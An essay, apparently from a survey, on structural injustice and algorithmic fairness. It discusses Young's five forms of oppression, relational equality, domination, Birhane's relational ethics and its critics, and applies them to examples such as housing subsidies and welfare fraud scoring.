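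Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people have to take as given when they act, including the roads and rail lines that earlier planners chose. Structures last only because people, including those they harm, keep acting on them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because others regard suburbs as more comfortable. When many people act on that belief, shops and good schools follow them, and some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. This makes the belief more accurate, and the demand it creates helps to price Sandy out.

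### Oppression without a tyrant

Many theories of justice ask who should get what. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Young on Justice*, Young thought this approach worked for economic justice but objected to treating it as the whole subject, because people who look only at shares can miss domination and oppression. In the reprinted essay *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), she says that justice also covers decision-making, the division of labor, and culture. For example, two employees may earn the same while only one has any say in how they do their job, and a pay rise for the other would not change that.

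"Oppression" used to mean the tyranny of a ruling group, as in South Africa under apartheid. Young follows the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s, which extended the word to disadvantages that arise from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society. Most people who maintain these practices are just doing their jobs. A group can therefore be oppressed without having an oppressor, although Young holds that some other group is always privileged in relation to it. She accepts that individuals also harm members of oppressed groups on purpose.

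Only social groups can be oppressed in this sense. The philosopher George Sher objects that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so singling out race or sex is favouritism. Young answers that Black Americans and women are social groups, not aggregates such as people who drive the same make of car, because they share a history and a social status and many of them identify with the group. Her answer gives auditors a reason to compare some groups and not others, which no fairness formula provides.

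It also limits what the theory covers. Algorithms constantly form new aggregates, such as people whose browsing resembles that of past defaulters. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, thinks these people may suffer an injustice, but that "oppression" is the wrong word for it. The borrower who is refused every loan because of her first name would be one of them.

### The five forms

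Young thinks no single definition fits every oppressed group, so she describes five forms of oppression, which a group may suffer in any combination. Naudts looks for each of them in data-driven systems.

Exploitation means that one group works under another's control and for the other's benefit. Naudts's main example is the people in low-income countries who label training data. They sort violent, sexual and hateful material, often with little psychological support, and automated systems pay them by the task, which pushes them to view more of this material. McFadden and Alvarez (2024), in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower*, mention Kenyan workers who earned $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic. Users get a more pleasant product from this work, but comparing the model's error rates could not reveal the exploitation, because the rates would be the same if the workers earned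 ten times as much.

Marginalization is exclusion from social life. According to a summary published by Oxford University Press, it happens when a group is shut out of the labour market. Naudts also applies the term to people who are missing from data. A Boston app used the motion sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. Poorer people were less likely to own a smartphone, and among older residents ownership could be as low as 16%, so the city would learn least about the streets of people with the fewest resources. An unrepaired road is a mild harm compared with permanent unemployment, but the same gap in the data matters more when the data are used to guide medical care.

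Collecting more data doesn't always help marginalized people, because they can also be too visible. Welfare applicants often have to give up their privacy to get benefits, and sex workers or political dissidents may have good reasons to stay out of the records. Naudts thinks a society can neglect the interests of people who need to remain invisible by doing too little for them.

Powerless people have no authority over the rules they live by, even through a representative. A retired lawyer who never goes online and a poor person may both be missing from the data, but the lawyer can still make politicians listen to her, while the poor person usually can't. Naudts discusses delivery drivers as an example of exploitation, but they illustrate powerlessness equally well. Software manages their work in ways they can't see or change, and they work as hard as they can for fear that it will dismiss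 them.

Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's experience becomes the norm and everyone else counts as deviant. Some airport body scanners are designed around a fixed idea of what male and female bodies look like, so they wrongly mark transgender travellers as security threats. The search that may follow is an example of the fifth form, violence. Any traveller may face an invasive search after a technical fault, but on Young's view such searches are oppressive in a social context where members of some groups can expect them and others accept them.

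A model-level fairness measure could detect some of these harms. The scanner has a higher false positive rate for transgender travellers than for others, so it fails separation, but an auditor could establish this only by recording who is transgender. An auditor could also check the pothole app by counting reports per street. Exploitation and powerlessness are harder to detect with such measures because they concern how people build and control a system more than what it predicts.

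Naudts treats domination as a separate injustice. One person dominates another when they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. A company that can rewrite a platform's rules overnight has this power over the people who depend on the platform. Naudts traces this idea, which Young adopted, to the philosopher Philip Pettit.

### What comparisons between groups leave out

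Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most fairness measures are rules for distributing something, such as jobs, loans or, in the case of separation, accuracy. Her example, which resembles Sandy's, is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has helped to drive up housing costs. Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm, which the company has made satisfy a fairness measure in response to public pressure. She gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has built social justice into its software. Mandy still can't afford the rent and will probably fall into debt.

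Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loan matters little as long as the company keeps making the city unaffordable. Part of the problem is an ordinary bad outcome, which a forecast of the loan's effects on borrowers, like the one Liu and colleagues built, could include. But comparing borrowers would not reveal that the company helped create the need for the loans. The example is also less structural than Sandy's, because one powerful company did much of the damage and critics could blame it. Kasirzadeh wants to keep fairness measures, but she thinks their importance depends on the power relations around the algorithm.

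In health care, injustice can enter before anyone trains a model. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, report that cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people in the United States, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. A model for cystic fibrosis could be equally accurate for every patient, and an audit comparing those patients would not reveal that nobody had the money to build a sickle cell model. Injustice can also enter after the model is finished. A rich hospital can have its doctors check the model's output, while a poor one may have to rely on it because it has too few doctors, so the same error rate can do more harm there.

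Lin and Chen define AI bias by its effects in society. They say it exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse, exposing some groups to undeserved burdens and giving others unearned benefits. They ask whether a system reduces or increases differences of power between groups, and who had a say in building it. Some of the wrongs they describe don't involve a shortage of anything. For example, a health-tracking app that was supposed to be comprehensive had no way to record menstruation, which implied that women's health was unimportant.

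In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim divide the theory into two parts: an explanation of how social structures disadvantage a group, and a theory of justice that says why this is wrong. They illustrate the first part with the health-risk product that Obermeyer and his colleagues studied, asking why less money was spent on Black patients' care. Doctors may respond less to Black patients because of unexamined assumptions. In many areas Black patients live farther from medical services. They also trust the medical system less, and the Tuskegee syphilis study can't fully explain this, since many Black Americans have not heard of it. Few of these explanations require conscious racism. Together they suggest that a new target variable can correct the score without changing the conditions behind the lower spending, such as distance from a clinic.

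Himmelreich and Lim also explain why fairness is not enough. They mostly understand fairness as formal equality, or treating like cases alike, and injustice makes it hard to know which cases are alike. If a company hires Emily instead of Lakisha because Emily has better qualifications, it matters whether Lakisha would have had the same qualifications in a just society. Even a correctly applied rule can preserve an unjust pattern, as when a university admits only applicants with high test scores and some communities have bad schools. Many philosophers would reply that fairness includes substantive equality, in which case the disagreement is partly about what the word "fairness" means.

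Disadvantages can also add up across decisions, which audits of single systems miss. Suppose members of one group are 5% less likely than others to get through each of ten successive decisions about schools, jobs, loans and housing. They will get through all ten only about 60% as often, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. An auditor who examines one decision will find a gap that looks too small to worry about. Naudts adds that an audit covers only one moment and the people who managed to apply, and that losing a job also means losing everything the job would have made possible.

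Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued in 2019 that fairness research has inherited the limits of antidiscrimination thinking. One of these limits is a focus on finding bad actors, which in fairness research means finding bad algorithms. Lin and Chen cite her complaint that this search draws attention away from the social and cultural setting. Such a search would not explain the harm in Sandy's story, which involves no bad actor.

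Another limit is that auditors often consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 400 qualified people, 100 in each of four groups, and wrongly rejects 10 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 10 white women. It passes separate audits for race and sex because it rejects 20% of Black applicants, white applicants, men and women. Yet it rejects 30% of Black women and 30% of white men. An auditor can compare these smaller groups, as the facial recognition research did, so the fault is more in how people use the measures than in the measures. But an auditor would need to know some history to say whether the results for Black women and white men are equally serious.

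Finally, Hoffmann argues that the debate considers too narrow a set of goods. Measures of fairness are better suited to things that somebody can hand out and count, such as jobs and university places, than to respect or the way a search engine portrays Black women.

### Who has to act

The usual way to assign responsibility is to find out who caused a harm and whether that person could have known better. Young calls this the liability model. Lin and Chen explain that it requires control and knowledge, and that AI often weakens both. Many people and technologies contribute to an AI system, so there may be no one with enough control over its final effects, and even its engineers may not fully understand how it reaches its results.

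Young keeps liability for ordinary wrongdoing, so a developer who hides a test result showing the product is unsafe still deserves blame. For structural injustice, she proposes a second kind of responsibility, which belongs to everyone whose actions help sustain the unjust structure. This responsibility is forward-looking and involves no guilt. People meet it by working with others to change the structure, since nobody can do so alone. She applied the idea to consumers and clothing companies whose purchases keep sweatshops in business.

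In a later book, Young argued that how much each person should do, and what kind of action they should take, depends on four factors. People with more power over the structure should use it. Those who benefit from the structure have privilege, so they have more resources to spare for changing it. The victims have the greatest interest in change and often know best how the injustice works, so Young expects them to take part too. People who already belong to an organised group, such as a union or a church, have a collective ability that isolated individuals lack.

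Suppose 1,000 families in Sandy's city are eligible for a housing subsidy, but the city can pay for only 300. Its housing agency buys software to rank families by their risk of becoming homeless. The ranking may satisfy separation or sufficiency, but 700 families will get no subsidy however the software ranks them.

The developer has power over the target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. If the records count only people who enter a shelter, the model will overlook a family that moves between relatives' sofas, and the developer is the first person who could notice. Lin and Chen describe a case where the choice of target mattered, in which Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the severity that doctors assigned. The model accounted for much more of the extra pain of poor and non-white patients than the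 standard guidelines did, which suggests that the guidelines had missed physical causes. The developer of the housing software also earns money because the city has to ration homes, and so has a privilege in Young's sense. An employee who has little power alone may have more through a professional body.

The purchasing agency decides whether to buy the ranking and what to use it for. It knows how many families it turns away, and can publish that figure instead of announcing that its software is fair. One agency may be too small a customer to make a supplier change its product, but twenty agencies buying together might be able to.

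The legislature has the most power, because it can change how many families need the ranking. It could pay for more subsidies, allow more apartments near suburban jobs, or limit deposits. Limiting deposits to one month's rent might have helped Sandy more than any improvement in the software. Legislators may have reasons not to act, since homeowners vote and many benefit from high prices. Kasirzadeh reports Young's view that people with an interest in keeping a structure usually have to be pressured, and that the weak can often do little except organise to apply that pressure.

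### Complicity and control

Young assigns responsibility without accusing anyone, but some of her successors do make accusations. Lin and Chen call everyone who takes part in an unjust structure "structurally complicit", including ordinary users who leave decisions about AI to others. They mean this as a reason to act, not as a verdict of guilt. McFadden and Alvarez go much further, arguing that computer scientists uphold racism, capitalism, patriarchy, colonialism and ableism, that they have the education and resources to know better, and that their failure to do so is a choice "even if unintentional". On this view, much AI ethics research is performative because it reduces a measured disparity but leaves in place the system that produced the disparity.

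McFadden and Alvarez use the prediction of reoffending as their test case. Researchers have spent years improving the statistics of tools like COMPAS, but few have asked why the United States, with 4% of the world's people, has 16% of its prisoners. McFadden and Alvarez want such tools abolished. They count datasheets and better governance as reforms, and they think reforms improve technology a little but can also entrench the system.

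The complaint about research priorities is fair, and Narayanan makes a similar one. The accusation against individuals is weaker, because an unintentional choice is an odd basis for blame, and Young's theory was meant to explain how people can sustain an injustice without knowing it. McFadden and Alvarez also cite a survey of technology workers in which 43% of people of colour reported problems because of their race, against 19% of white people. This is evidence about workplaces, and only weak evidence about the software. Abolishing a risk tool would leave judges, who have their own biases, to decide on bail without it. McFadden and Alvarez would answer that they want to abolish more than the tool, but they admit that nobody yet knows how.

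*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* attributes the injustice mainly to who owns the technology. It uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between state power, which rests on making and enforcing rules; economic power, which rests on resources; and social power, which rests on people's ability to cooperate voluntarily. It argues that social power would control the other two in a just society, whereas economic power does so in the development of algorithms. Large technology companies fund research, hire the best people, own the hardware and lobby governments. Even free software, which volunteers could in theory control, depends on these companies, because Meta, Google and Nvidia maintain or fund the most widely used tools for building models.

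This explains why better measures might change little, since a company can adopt any measure and still decide alone which products to build. But the paper maps power with diagrams and examples and doesn't test whether socially controlled algorithms would be fairer. Economic power also can't explain every unjust algorithm, because police forces and welfare offices choose many of the worst ones. And if a handful of companies do control development, the injustice is less diffuse than in Sandy's case, which makes it more reasonable to hold those companies liable in the ordinary way.

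### Bias and reasonable disagreement

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that many critics are not entitled to call an algorithm biased. Calling an algorithm biased normally means demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. People who put power behind a moral demand, through a law, an official guideline or a protest, should be able to justify it to everyone. They can't if others could reasonably disagree, meaning that people who reason without mistakes, have equally good evidence and want to do what is right would still disagree, and pressing the demand anyway is authoritarian. According to the paper, most definitions of algorithmic bias fail this requirement because they assume that inequality is wrong in itself, while reasonable people may hold that justice only requires everyone to have enough, or only forbids force and fraud.

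In one example, a tool detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Without it, trained staff detect 90% of serious cases in every group. With it, they detect 97% in an ethnic minority and 100% among everyone else. Both groups are better off, but the tool creates a gap between them. An egalitarian will find at least one thing wrong with the tool. Someone who thinks that justice requires only a decent minimum will not, so the paper concludes that critics should not call it biased. If the tool detected only 89% of the minority's cases, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and people with any reasonable view of justice could object.

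The paper also holds that contributing to an injustice is not always wrong. For example, Taylor Swift benefits from prejudices about race, sexuality and looks, and every ticket she sells widens the resulting inequality, yet she does nothing wrong by selling tickets. Under the paper's definition, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable view of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users have neglected a responsibility.

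Himmelreich and Lim's account suggests a reply. They also start from deep disagreement about values, but they hold that anyone who exercises power must justify it to the people subject to it. Banks that refuse mortgages and hospitals that choose whom to treat also exercise power. If critics must justify their demands to a bank, the bank must justify its algorithm to the applicants it rejects. A rule that favors the least demanding view protects whatever the powerful are already doing.

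Young's theory also relies less on equality than the objection implies. Young condemns domination and the loss of opportunities to develop one's abilities, and the paper notes that classical liberals support some protection against private domination. It also concedes that libertarians may regard part of the racial wealth gap in the United States as unjust, because slavery and violent intimidation helped to create it. The paper's own definition is also narrow in requiring lower accuracy for the group that suffers, so it could never apply to Green's perfect predictor, whatever injustice had produced the outcomes.

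The objection succeeds against Lin and Chen's definition, at least if that definition covers every tool that widens a gap. It would be strange to use the same word for a tool that helps both groups unequally and one that harms a group. But this is no reason to give up the structural account. A critic can point out that the retinopathy tool widens a gap, explain why, and say who could narrow it, without accusing the hospital of wrongdoing. Young agrees that people can contribute to structural injustice without doing wrong.

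### Whose task it is to repair society

The paper extends its example to raise a different objection. Members of the minority make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those whom staff refer to a specialist. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, and they can't afford to take time off for an eye test. The tool doesn't remove this barrier. For every 1,000 people referred before the tool was introduced, 73 belonged to the minority and 927 did not. With the tool, the numbers rise to about 79 and 1,030, so the minority's share falls to 7.1%. The injustice is real, but the paper questions whether a diagnostic tool, or even a hospital, should have to solve discrimination at work.

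There are good reasons to leave such problems to the state. It can tax and legislate, and voters can remove the people who run it. Engineers have no mandate to redesign society, as Lazar and Stone point out, and may do it badly. Himmelreich and Lim reply that this argument underestimates private power, because large technology companies and billionaires now also shape people's prospects.

That is a good answer for a company whose products reach hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't show what duties three engineers in an eye clinic have. Kasirzadeh's answer suits them better. She thinks a computer scientist has a duty to build a fair algorithm and also a duty, as a citizen, to work against structural injustice. The engineers can then build an accurate tool at work and support better employment law in their own time. Young's four considerations can help decide who should do the rest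 of the work. The hospital can't end discrimination by employers, but it can offer evening appointments to help people who lose pay by coming during the day. The engineers can at least tell the hospital that the tool will not reach patients who never attend.

So the objection is correct that different people have different tasks, but Young says this too. The objection would count against her theory only if the engineers were responsible for nothing beyond the tool. In that case, nobody who knew about the missing patients would have to mention them, and the ministry responsible might never find out.

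### When everyone is responsible

A more practical worry is that a responsibility shared by nearly everybody gives individuals no guidance. Lin and Chen raise this worry themselves and accept that their claim may seem vague to a reader who wants to know what to do. They answer that responsibility in Young's sense sets a goal and leaves people to choose the means, and that a person's position narrows the choice. They also mention the philosopher Robin Zheng's proposal to start from social roles, so that a teacher, a parent or an employee can ask what a good person in that role would do to change the structure.

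This helps identify the kind of action to take, but neither proposal specifies how much of her salary, time or career a developer should risk, or when she has done enough. Ordinary duties of charity are equally open-ended, and most people do not conclude that they have no such duties. A company can exploit the vagueness more easily than a person can, by publishing one report on inequality and declaring its share done.

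Critics also fear that the theory excuses people, because a developer may feel entitled to do nothing about a biased model if society is to blame for it. Himmelreich and Lim reply that people can be responsible for fixing a problem without being to blame for it. If I accidentally spill water on your laptop, I am not to blame, but I should still pay for the repair. This example is of limited help because everyone can see who spilled the water, whereas in Sandy's city thousands of people each contributed a little to the harm.

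Kasirzadeh's better reply is that people who ignore a forward-looking responsibility may deserve blame later. A developer may be blameless when he trains a model on records that turn out to omit poor families. But if someone shows him the omission and he doesn't correct it when he could, he can no longer blame society. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, among others, has criticised Young for keeping blame out of political responsibility, and cases like this one support the criticism. They also show that diffuse causes need not excuse everyone, provided someone tells the people with power what their systems are doing and keeps a record of having told them.

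## Relational accounts of harm and equality

Telling an organisation how its software affects people achieves little if nobody there has to listen. On a relational view of equality, lacking the standing to be heard is itself an injustice, whatever the person ends up receiving. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's relational ethics is a separate project, which concerns how people become who they are and how others can know them. On both views, comparing outcomes between groups cannot settle whether an algorithm is just, but someone could accept either view without the other.

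### Standing as an equal

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued for relational equality in her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* At the time, many egalitarians held that justice should compensate people for bad luck, including the bad luck of being born without marketable talents. Anderson imagined the letters a government would have to send with the money, informing some citizens that they qualified because they were untalented or ugly. The letters would insult their recipients, even though the payments might even out people's shares. She concluded that the aim of equality is to end oppression and create a society whose members relate as equals. Resources matter because people need enough of them to escape oppressive relationships and take part as citizens, but Anderson doesn't require equal amounts beyond that.

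A decision can therefore wrong someone even when groups receive equal shares. Suppose a hospital uses software to allocate scans, and Black and white patients with the same symptoms get scans equally often. Patients of both races complain that the software misreads their symptoms, but staff investigate only the white patients' complaints. Counting scans would not reveal this problem. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, treats the dismissal of people's concerns about an algorithm as a relational injustice. It also holds that an algorithm is unjust if people use it for aims that undermine patients' equal respect and dignity, whether or not it is biased in a technical sense. Relational egalitarians still have a reason to compare shares, because a consistently smaller share may be a sign that others feel free to ignore a group.

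### From persons to data

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, starts from a claim about what a person is, based partly on Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy and way of life in which people become persons through their relations with others. John Mbiti wrote, "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, explain that on this view even a baby becomes a human being only once it interacts with others. Birhane also draws on enactive cognitive science, which studies the mind as something living bodies do in engaging with the world and each other. Its proponents describe bodies as unfinished processes that have "more in common with hurricanes than with statues", and deny that anyone can truly average them.

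Birhane's view of knowledge draws on Afro-feminist thought, especially the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes book learning from the wisdom that comes with experience. Powerful people can manage with book learning, but people living under oppression need wisdom to survive, and they test their beliefs in conversation with their community. The cognitive scientist Hanne De Jaegher similarly compares knowing a person to loving one, because both depend on who is doing it and on what happens between the two people. If knowledge works like this, it matters who builds the systems. Birhane thinks the elite white men who dominate computing see only part of the world and are badly placed to recognise injustice.

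Birhane contrasts this picture with rationalism, which she traces through Descartes, who wanted to build knowledge on reason alone, and Newton, whose mechanics predicts the future of separate bodies from their present state. She argues that data science has inherited the ideal of a neutral observer who stands outside the world. But somebody decides what is worth measuring, and cleaning a dataset removes much of the context in which people produced it. A model then finds patterns in what remains and, without identifying their causes, uses them to make predictions. These predictions also change the world, because once employers and police sort people with labels such as "employable" or "criminal", the labels become norms that people have to fit. Birhane concludes that there is no single correct description of society that engineers could restore by fixing biased data.

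Birhane's later points are stronger than the earlier ones. Someone can agree that a dataset omits important context without believing that people become persons through others. The comparison with hurricanes doesn't show that people are unpredictable either, since meteorologists forecast the paths of hurricanes quite well. Better evidence comes from a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, in which 160 teams tried to predict how families' lives would turn out. Even the best models did only slightly better than a simple one with a few variables. But this is an objection about accuracy, which a defender of model-level measures could share. The point about norms is stronger because it would apply even to a perfect predictor.

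Other work in AI ethics also draws on Ubuntu. *Understanding AI and power* describes how Sabelo Mhlambi uses it to ground personhood in community and shared humanity instead of individual autonomy. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on medicine in Africa, shows more practically what relational obligations involve. In a clinic with few resources, a decision to refer a patient elsewhere depends on whether she can get there and on who relies on her at home. An algorithm may recommend the referral for good medical reasons and still leave duties to her and her family unmet. Even if a developer added transport to the data, someone would still have to arrange her journey.

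### What Birhane asks for

*Algorithmic Injustices* (Birhane and Cummins, 2019) had already set out four demands, and the later paper adds the point about who does the knowing. One demand is that developers start with the people a system affects most, even if a different solution would benefit the majority. This means asking what a product is for and whom it harms before choosing a fairness measure. Another is that they put understanding before prediction. If researchers see a pattern in prison data on who commits crimes, they should find out what history and conditions produced it before anyone uses it to forecast crime.

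Another demand is to keep definitions of fairness, bias and justice partly open to revision, because what a society considers fair changes. Finally, developers should recognise that classifying people helps to create a social order and is never just a technical task.

Birhane and Cummins call technical solutions necessary, but warn that they can hide a bias while giving the impression of having removed it. Birhane's call to put understanding first mainly concerns predictions of social outcomes. It applies less to urgent clinical predictions, such as which patient may stop breathing tonight, because a nurse has to act before anyone could study the hospital's history.

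Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives measurement more credit. It ranks datasheets and model cards among the field's most consequential tools and describes audits as an effective form of oversight. The entry never mentions relational ethics, but it repeats many of the same criticisms. For example, it reports critics' argument that "algorithmic bias" is an abstract term that makes racism and misogyny sound like accidents. Birhane also cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models made racist associations with African American dialect even when nobody mentioned race. Training the models on human feedback made the problem worse by concealing it. The entry mostly reports other people's arguments, so it shows what Birhane considers important more reliably than what she would defend.

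The entry also describes a change in research on facial recognition. Researchers first compared the technology's accuracy across groups, and more recently have asked whether anyone should use it for surveillance, however accurate it becomes. Birhane recommended this order of questions in 2021.

### Who appears in AI ethics papers

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, tested whether researchers were dealing with actual harms and unequal power. They analysed 526 of the 535 papers from the first four years (2018 to 2021) of two leading conferences, FAccT and AIES. Annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently rated 91% of the papers, with agreement scores of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

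They first classed each paper as concrete or abstract. Concrete papers discussed ethics in connection with an existing technology, particular people or a particular culture, while abstract ones relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematics. About 52% were concrete, and the share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. The annotators then rated how seriously each paper took the unequal effects of algorithms:

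| Rating | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Mentions no effects on people or groups | 213 (40%) |
| Weak | Mentions unequal effects in passing | 164 (31%) |
| Medium | Discusses them at length, but not as the main subject | 88 (17%) |
| Strong | Makes them the main subject | 47 (9%) |
| Inadequate | Handles them naively or harmfully | 14 (3%) |

The share of papers rated medium or strong rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021. Of the 299 papers rated weak, medium or strong, 169 named the groups they discussed. Race appeared in 102 papers and gender in 89, but class in only six and disability in five. Birhane and colleagues also examined how papers used ProPublica's COMPAS data. Many tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer but did not address how police decide whom to treat as a suspect, or what would help people rejoin society after prison.

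The survey is good evidence that most papers at these conferences said little about the people whom algorithms harm, at least until 2021, but weaker evidence that this made the papers poor. A proof like Kleinberg and colleagues' would presumably count as abstract, yet it showed that COMPAS could not satisfy both sides' measures of fairness. Close agreement between annotators shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but not that its criteria are the right ones.

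The "inadequate" rating is the most debatable. One paper that received it described a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who would be arrested again, so that social services could prepare to help them. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged the paper's healthy discussion of equity, but objected that it barely considered the system from the point of view of the people arrested and ignored the racism behind many arrests. Still, the project used predictions to help people rather than jail them, which many critics of COMPAS have recommended.

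### Power that nobody can check

In a 2020 article in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri proposed that people stop asking whether AI is good or fair and ask instead how it shifts power. In Birhane and colleagues' summary, ethical work should improve the lives of the most marginalized people and move power towards them. Answering Kalluri's question requires comparing what people can do to one another before and after a system is introduced. Software that screens tenants equally accurately in every group gives landlords more information about tenants without giving tenants any about landlords. A searchable record of landlords' evictions and neglected repairs would shift power towards tenants.

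Kalluri's question of how AI shifts power isn't enough on its own, because a tool that helps a small gang break into hospital computers also shifts power to the less powerful. The gang isn't marginalized in Kalluri's sense, but explaining why requires a theory of injustice, such as Young's account of the five forms of oppression.

Domination is one possible explanation of what goes wrong when power shifts towards those who already have it. *Automated Decision-Making as Domination* (2024), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, follows Young in arguing from domination, and places the injustice of automated decisions there rather than in unfair allocation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists mostly agree that domination is unjust, unconstrained power to define other people or control the conditions in which they act. An organisation that scores people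 can do both when it labels someone a bad risk and the label then determines the terms on which she can borrow or rent.

On Pettit's view, the power to interfere arbitrarily is enough for domination. A lender with an accurate model can therefore dominate borrowers who have no way to make it justify its decisions, while a lender with a worse model might not if courts and regulators could force it to give reasons and correct its mistakes. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a broader case for applying this view of freedom, called republicanism, to AI.

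*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that people should ask whether a system may have power over anyone before asking whether it uses that power fairly. Otherwise, by discussing fairness, they tacitly endorse whoever already makes the decisions. This is a good reason to look beyond fairness, but the first question need not be settled before the second. Even if an agency has no right to ration food, the people in line still have an interest in how evenly it does so.

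Automation can also reduce domination. An official with wide discretion can favour friends or punish an applicant for being rude, while software applies the same rule to everyone. Sparks and Jayaram, writing about government by automated decisions, also explore why freedom from domination or social equality might still require some human discretion. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, so on his account people can use software to dominate others, but the software itself can't. The official's discretion may pass to whoever chooses the target variable and the threshold. Applicants gain from the change only if they can hold that person to account more easily than they could the official.

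### A benefit claim scored correctly

Suppose a woman on housing benefit belongs to a savings club whose twelve members each pay in $100 a month and take turns collecting the $1,200. When her turn comes, the money goes into her bank account. The welfare office looks for claimants with undeclared income using a model that satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The model gives her a high score, and the office stops her benefit. The decision is correct under the office's rules, because any deposit over $1,000 counts as income and she hadn't declared it. The letter notifying her gives no reason, she can't find out what raised her score, and no official has the authority to hear her explanation.

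The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the complaint that someone treated a person worse than they treated others from the complaint that they did not treat her as they should have. In US constitutional law, the first mostly belongs to equal protection and the second to due process. The office refuses everyone a hearing, so the woman has only the second complaint, and no comparison between groups will explain what is wrong.

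For Anderson, the problem is the claimant's unequal relationship with the office. Officials can search her bank account and question every deposit, but she can't question them. Citizens who can pay their own rent don't have to accept this treatment. Returning the money would not by itself make her an equal.

On the domination account, the wrong began before the letter arrived. The office could have stopped her benefit in any month without justifying it, so even claimants with low scores have to live cautiously. Kwak and Stefflbauer discuss Mark Bovens's theory of accountability, in which a decision-maker must explain itself to a forum that can respond and impose consequences. A written reason and an independent appeal would give the woman such a forum.

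Birhane would probably not be satisfied with an appeal, because a tribunal that applied the same rule would also find undeclared income, even though, over a year, the woman gets back only what she pays in. The rule treats money that circulates among twelve people as one person's earnings, and bank records alone can't reveal the mistake. An office that began by consulting its claimants would have learned about the clubs before it trained a model, and could have changed the definition of income.

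The answer to Kalluri's question depends on what the model replaced. If caseworkers used to listen to claimants and let such deposits pass, power has moved from the woman to the office and perhaps to its software supplier. If they used to stop people's benefits arbitrarily, she may have lost no power.

Hearings leave staff less time to pay other claimants, but only people whose benefit has stopped need an appeal. The office may learn of many errors only when claimants contest them, so a defender who replies that a hearing would not have changed the result is assuming that the office knows its score is right.

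### St Johns's objections

St Johns's *Against Relationality* is the most critical response to Birhane in a debate in GRACE, a student-edited journal at Stanford. St Johns accepts that Western rationality has a long history of serving colonialism. But she thinks Birhane sets a rationalist West against a relational Global South, when the idea of lived experience has Western roots in the work of the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. Dilthey wanted to combine the understanding that comes from experience with rational explanation.

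The history is useful, but Birhane anticipated much of the criticism. Her list of relational approaches includes the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and complexity science, and she writes that the relational and the rational overlap with fuzzy boundaries. The remaining objection is to her emphasis, since she also calls rationalism the orthodoxy of Western thought. Even sympathetic readers find relational and rational approaches hard to separate. Bayrau and Chinganga, in *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, write as African scientists who find her persuasive but also benefit from the Bayesian statistics she criticises.

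St Johns also argues that lived experience can support any politics. The writer Ernst Jünger, who despised liberal democracy, drew on his experience of the First World War. Birhane could answer that she gives priority to the experience of people whom a system harms, not to experience in general. But then something other than experience has to determine who those people are, and Birhane's own evidence for this is often error rates.

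St Johns's best example is that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications, which nobody could show without statistics. She accuses Birhane of rejecting the methods that reveal it. The accusation is wrong, because Birhane asks how data can help people understand inequality and later counted ratings for 526 papers. The example does limit Birhane's claim that the people who suffer most from a harm are best able to recognise it. No Black patient in Obermeyer's study could have seen from their own treatment that a cost-based score was passing over sicker people. Birhane concedes that some algorithmic harms are invisible to both designers and communities.

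St Johns says that an ethics based on lived experience becomes relativistic and loses the idea that some acts are always wrong. Birhane writes that her view is "not a call to relativism", and that she objects only to final answers in a changing world. She never treats the welfare of the most marginalized people as open to revision. This fixed commitment answers the charge of relativism, but it also means she relies on at least one general principle of the kind she distrusts.

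### When relations oppress

People can also suffer because of the relations that make them who they are. Ubuntu became politically prominent in the 1980s, when southern African countries were moving to majority rule. Its advocates appealed to precolonial life to unite divided societies. Kwak and Stefflbauer report criticism that people have since used Ubuntu to justify patriarchal and nationalist practices, and St Johns makes a similar point about natural hierarchies in African ethics. Kwak and Stefflbauer reply that critics should consider the colonial context, and that some Afro-feminists now combine Ubuntu with Western feminism. The colonial context helps explain why people resist outside criticism, but it doesn't show that the practices are acceptable.

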